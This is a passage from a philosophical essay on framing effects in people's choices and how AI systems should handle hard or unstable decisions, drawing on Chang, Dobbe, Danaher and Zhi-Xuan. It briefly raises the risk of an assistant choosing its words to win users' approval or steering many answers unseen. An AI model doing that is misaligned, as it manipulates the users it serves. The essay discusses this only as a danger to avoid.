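Showing people both wordings reveals the 50 in 100 whose answers conflict, so the system needs a rule for those cases. If it acts only when a person approves under both wordings, it will act for 30 people in 100. If it acts unless the person refuses under both, it will act for 80. Either way, the default decides for the 50, as the wording would have if they had seen only one. Requiring two approvals makes sense when an act is irreversible and waiting does little harm, but waiting may be fatal for a kidney patient.

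Telling people that answers change with wording or order requires evidence about the question at hand, and researchers have tested few questions for these effects. A warning based on studies of trolley cases might be wrong about a decision to report a colleague.

Whether someone reverses an earlier decision can also depend on how the question is worded. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have decided that her rule was too strict, or she may just be hungry. If an assistant asked every week whether to keep a decision, choosing one of two wordings at random, a person whose answer depends on the wording would change the decision about every other week. The assistant could ask for confirmation under both wordings before reversing anything, but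 this would protect the first decision even if it had depended on the wording too. The assistant should also keep an exact record of the first decision, since people sometimes defend choices they never made.

An institution can choose a procedure, such as giving a kidney to whoever has waited longer, before anyone knows whom it will favour. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) treat uncertainty about values in AI system design as a form of vagueness and propose that the people affected deal with it through explicit commitments.

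Returning hard choices to individuals is impractical when a decision has to be fast, as Wang points out, and it also burdens them. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes good for machines to leave a gap in which no person is responsible. A relative who would otherwise have to choose which of two patients lives might well agree. But such a gap is dangerous if the system's designers use it to avoid answering for a procedure they chose.

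### Settling a choice by committing to it

So far, the person's answer has been either a report of their values or a response to the wording. Ruth Chang, who argued that some options are on a par, thinks a person can also settle a choice by committing to one option. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she attributes the difficulty of such choices to parity rather than to ignorance or an inability to compare the options. In *Human in the Loop!*, she welcomes machines' help with decisions such as whether to marry or go to war. But in a hard choice, in words that Wang quotes, a machine "should halt its processing and await human input".

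According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang distinguishes committing from drifting. Suppose Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners. Someone who commits to Harry puts themselves behind something about him, which makes him more valuable to them and so the best choice. Someone who drifts into a life with Harry has also chosen him, but he remains on a par with the others. Chang thinks machines can never make such commitments. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she therefore calls for AI systems that recognise hard choices and present them to us. According to the article, forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values.

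In the earlier model, the person accepts any weight on lives from 0.4 to 0.6, which leaves act A unranked against act B at *x* = 5. Committing to saving lives might narrow this range to between 0.52 and 0.6, so that A ranks higher. Chang goes further and claims that committing gives the person a new reason to choose A.

A person who follows the wording seems to be drifting. A committed person should give the same answer a month later under a new wording, but this test isn't sufficient, because people can also commit to whatever the first wording brought to mind. Showing people both wordings before they commit reduces that risk. If the error reading is right, one option was already better by the person's own values, so committing to the other would change those values rather than reveal them.

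I find Chang's view most convincing for choices about one's own life. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin’s paradox, and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) extends it to medical decisions, where those involved might commit to caring more about relieving suffering than about prolonging life, or the reverse. But a doctor who commits to helping the young doesn't weaken an older patient's claim to a kidney, and a bystander can't make it permissible to push a man off a bridge by committing to saving as many lives as possible. When a choice affects other people, we also need some reason for them to accept the commitment, such as their consent or a fair procedure.

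Wang also doubts that every hard choice calls for a commitment. Flipping a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona seems fine to Wang, who thinks Chang would still find something wrong with it.

### Norms agreed for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for that reason in agreement among the people a system affects. They argue that these people should negotiate norms suited to the system's role, and that developers should align it with those norms. They consider preferences a poor target because people construct them from values and reasons, and because these preferences can conflict across contexts. On this view, an annotator's answers are evidence about what a good assistant would do. Annotators in RLHF already judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves.

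They suggest that a good assistant would admit that some choices are hard, and would help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best or trying to optimise the user's life. It would let the user's values change without manipulating them, and would refuse to help harm others. An assistant can follow these norms without deciding which option is right. People whose verdict on an act changes with the wording could still agree, under any wording, that an assistant shouldn't choose its words to get their approval.

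Norms that do settle cases are more vulnerable. Schelling's students largely shared the norm of favouring the poor but still gave incompatible answers about the tax gap, so agreeing on a norm doesn't ensure that people apply it consistently. Wang makes the related objection that the norms for a role can themselves leave options unranked. For example, an assistant that should be both kind and honest may still have to choose between the two.

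Negotiation can also depend on the frame. Some theories of fair agreement, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, require an agreement to leave everyone better off than they would be at a fair starting point. But the wording can change the starting point from which people count gains and losses, as in the disease problem. Negotiators might accept a rule when it is described as a benefit for patients who have waited longest and reject the same rule when it is described as a penalty for newcomers.

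To address the worry that people may fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could follow norms people would hypothetically accept. That makes agreement easier to reach, but someone still has to predict how people would answer a question, and the prediction may depend on how the question is put.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, identify further problems with norms written as ordinary text, including the guidelines that AI companies give their models. Political slogans can take them over, vague principles need constant patching as new cases arise, and institutions often renegotiate them too slowly. Edelman and colleagues propose recording values in a more structured form that includes the reasons behind them, though they acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. With the reasons on record, Schelling's students could have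 checked whether a surcharge served the same purpose as a reduction.

An advantage of agreed norms, even if their wording influenced the agreement, is that the people affected can read the text and object to it, whereas a system that words each question separately can influence thousands of answers without anyone seeing the pattern. Negotiators could test a draft before adopting it by describing it to one group in terms of who gains and to another in terms of who loses. If support collapsed in the second group, they would know they hadn't yet reached a stable agreement.
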